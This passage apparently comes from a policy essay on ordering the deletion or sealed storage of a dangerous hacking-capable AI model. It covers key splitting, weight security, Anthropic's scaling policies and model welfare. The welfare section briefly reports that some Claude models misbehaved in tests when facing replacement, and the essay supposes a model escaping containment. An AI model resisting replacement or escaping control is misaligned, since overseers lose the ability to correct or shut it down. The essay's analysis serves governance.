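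Restrictions do not stop someone who takes the weights without the filters. They also leave the company's own staff free to use the full model unless the court restricts internal use.

### Sealed storage

To seal a model, the developer encrypts the weights, moves the encrypted file to offline drives, and erases every other copy. It can then hand the drives to a third party, such as a government laboratory, or divide the key among several people or institutions so that none of them can open the file alone.

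The developer splits the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose five institutions hold shares and any three should be able to recover the key. The developer treats the key as a height on the vertical axis of a graph, picks a random parabola that crosses the axis at that height, and gives each institution a different point on the parabola. Three points determine a parabola, so any three institutions can work out where it crosses the axis. Two points leave every crossing height equally possible, so two dishonest institutions learn nothing about the key.

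The number of shares needed is a compromise between theft and loss. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking its share. With a single key holder, the chance of a leak is 5%. If a thief needs any three shares out of five, the chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

or about one in 860. The chance of losing the model by accident is equally small if each holder also has a 5% chance of mislaying its share, since three would have to disappear. Requiring all five shares would make theft almost impossible, but the chance that at least one went missing would be about 23%, and the model would then be gone for good. These figures assume that the failures are independent. Five government offices with the same security software would offer much less protection.

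Sealing a model requires the same search for hidden copies as deleting it and is equally hard to prove complete, so that difficulty is no reason to prefer either. But sealing lets the court order deletion later, whereas deletion can't be undone. If the court later decides that the model should be deleted, destroying any three of the five shares makes the encrypted file unreadable.

It is doubtful that a developer could guard the file itself. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, listed storage in an isolated, single-purpose network as a temporary measure for a model that needed better security. But the security standard this measure aimed to meet did not cover foreign state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or employees with regular access to the weights. For the most dangerous models, the company now recommends protection against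 even the best-resourced attackers, which is roughly the fourth of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this has become a recommendation for the whole industry.

These standards were written for models in use, which have to run on many chips in buildings full of staff. A sealed model does not have to run, so a vault could protect it much better. The main worry is then misuse by the custodian. An intelligence agency that held the hospital model might want to use it against another country's hospitals. Giving shares to the developer, a court and an independent laboratory would make that harder, although a government that could pressure all of them could still gain access to the model.

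Researchers also have to unseal the weights to study the model, at least inside a guarded facility, and the weights are exposed while they work.

| Measure applied to the hospital model | Effect on ordinary customers | Effect on someone who steals the weights | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Most hacking requests fail | Small; further training can probably restore the ability | Small, for the same reason |
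| Leaving material out of the next model | The next model hacks somewhat less well | Small; the thief can train the material back in | Small, for the same reason |
| Restricting functions or users | Most hacking requests fail until someone finds a way round | None | None, unless the order covers internal use |
| Sealed storage | Nobody can use the model | The thief also needs enough key shares | It cannot restart the model alone, but could train another |
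| Deletion | Nobody can use the model | Nothing to steal, unless a copy survives | It could train another |

Sealing the weights lowers the chance that a stored copy gets out, which is part of the formula in the section on proportionality. A government that wants deletion therefore has to justify it by the chance that remains after sealing.

### What the stored weights are good for

Suppose criminals use the hospital model in an attack, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer. The developer argues that the criminals could have carried out the attack without the model. To test that claim, the family's experts would want to run the model against a copy of the hospital's network. They could also test whether a safeguard the company had rejected would have stopped the attack, which they couldn't determine from logs of the model's output. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights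 after an emergency order would protect this kind of evidence.

Retraining would not bring the evidence back. Bogen and colleagues note that training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so the developer's lawyers could fairly object that a retrained model was not the one that helped the criminals.

People who want a model destroyed may first need it as evidence. A newspaper seeking a chatbot's destruction, for example, can best prove its case by making the model reproduce some of its articles. In May 2025 the court hearing the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The need for evidence is more a reason to postpone deletion than to keep a model forever, because lawsuits end and time limits prevent new ones. A court could order the weights sealed until any lawsuits have ended and the time limits have passed.

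Research is a longer-lasting reason to keep the weights. Moonshot could measure the effect of its data cuts only because it also had a more dangerous version trained without the cuts. Researchers with the hospital model and its checkpoints could learn when the hacking ability appeared and what warning signs preceded it, then look for those signs in other models. They could also use the model to find the flaws that hospitals need to repair before a rival model catches up.

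Opponents can reply that every researcher given access adds to the risk of a leak, and that researchers might learn much the same from a safer model. This reply is strong for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because a single leak could be catastrophic and few defenders would gain from repeating the dangerous experiments. It is weaker for a model that can help with hacking, because defenders need to find the same flaws as the attackers.

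A stored model can also return to use. After Fable 5, the obvious route is a better safeguard, but changes outside the model can also make its return possible. Anthropic recognised in its 2023 policy that a model might later need less protection if defences against hacking or biological weapons improved. Once the hospitals had repaired their systems, the hospital model could go back on sale even if its weights were unchanged.

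If the same model is restored, a company that uses it to read medical scans can resume without the new tests that a retrained replacement would need. The company still cannot use the model while it is in sealed storage.

### What Anthropic has promised to do with its weights

At least one developer has had a policy of deleting a model voluntarily in some circumstances. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide at once, it would first try temporary measures. If those failed and the danger came from customers, Anthropic would withdraw the model and could bring it back once the safeguards were ready. If the danger was theft, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It added that such strong restrictions should rarely be necessary.

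This followed much the same logic as the case for a deletion power. Theft was the only reason to delete, and deletion was the last resort. Anthropic also undertook not to train an equally capable model until its security was good enough. The clause would be a reasonable starting point for a regulator drafting a deletion power, although the regulator would need to add a hearing and an appeal, which a company doesn't need when it applies the clause to itself.

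Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version it listed as current on December 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and contains no commitment to delete weights. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. It promises to delay development or release only in limited circumstances, such as when it has an extremely capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

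Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does, so a company that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead. GovAI notes that Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy's lead developer also welcomed the end of some older requirements that had seemed to be "distorting our safety efforts".

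The argument about rivals is a stronger objection to pausing than to deletion. If a company cannot protect a dangerous model from thieves, having careless competitors does not make the model safer to keep. Those competitors make deletion less useful only if thieves could get something just as dangerous from one of them.

In November 2025, while the deletion clause was still in force, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all the models it had released publicly, and of models it would use heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. For more than three months, it was therefore committed both to keeping its released models and to deleting any model it could not secure. The two commitments would have conflicted only if a released model had turned out to need more protection than Anthropic could give it, and there is no public sign that this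 happened.

The preservation promise would not stop a court from ordering deletion. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. But the promise is evidence that a developer thinks long-term storage is practical, and it would make it harder to believe a company that claimed it had no choice but to destroy a model.

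Anthropic has since held models back without destroying them. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security work could catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

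### Whether deletion could harm the model

Some people also object to deletion for the model's sake. If an AI model can have experiences or interests, destroying its weights might wrong it in a way that storing them would not. Anthropic cited its models' possible welfare as one reason for promising to preserve their weights. Another was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, so the promise might make them safer. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced rules on "abusive behavior toward our models", which may reflect the same concern for welfare.

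Nobody knows whether current models have experiences, and there is no agreed test. Even if they do, it is unclear what they would lose by being deleted. A stored model is not running, so it presumably feels nothing, and a model that is stored permanently may be no better off than one that has been deleted. The main welfare objection to deletion is that it is irreversible and would happen before anyone can answer these questions. That objection has little force against a shutdown that preserves the weights.

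Public safety can outweigh this concern. If the hospital model is likely to escape and kill patients, their deaths are a known and serious harm, while the harm to the model is speculative. Most people would accept deletion in that case. They accept killing a dangerous animal that nobody can contain, even though an animal's capacity to suffer is far less doubtful than a model's. But few people would defend killing the animal if a secure enclosure were available, which suggests that deletion is also harder to justify when the model can be securely contained.
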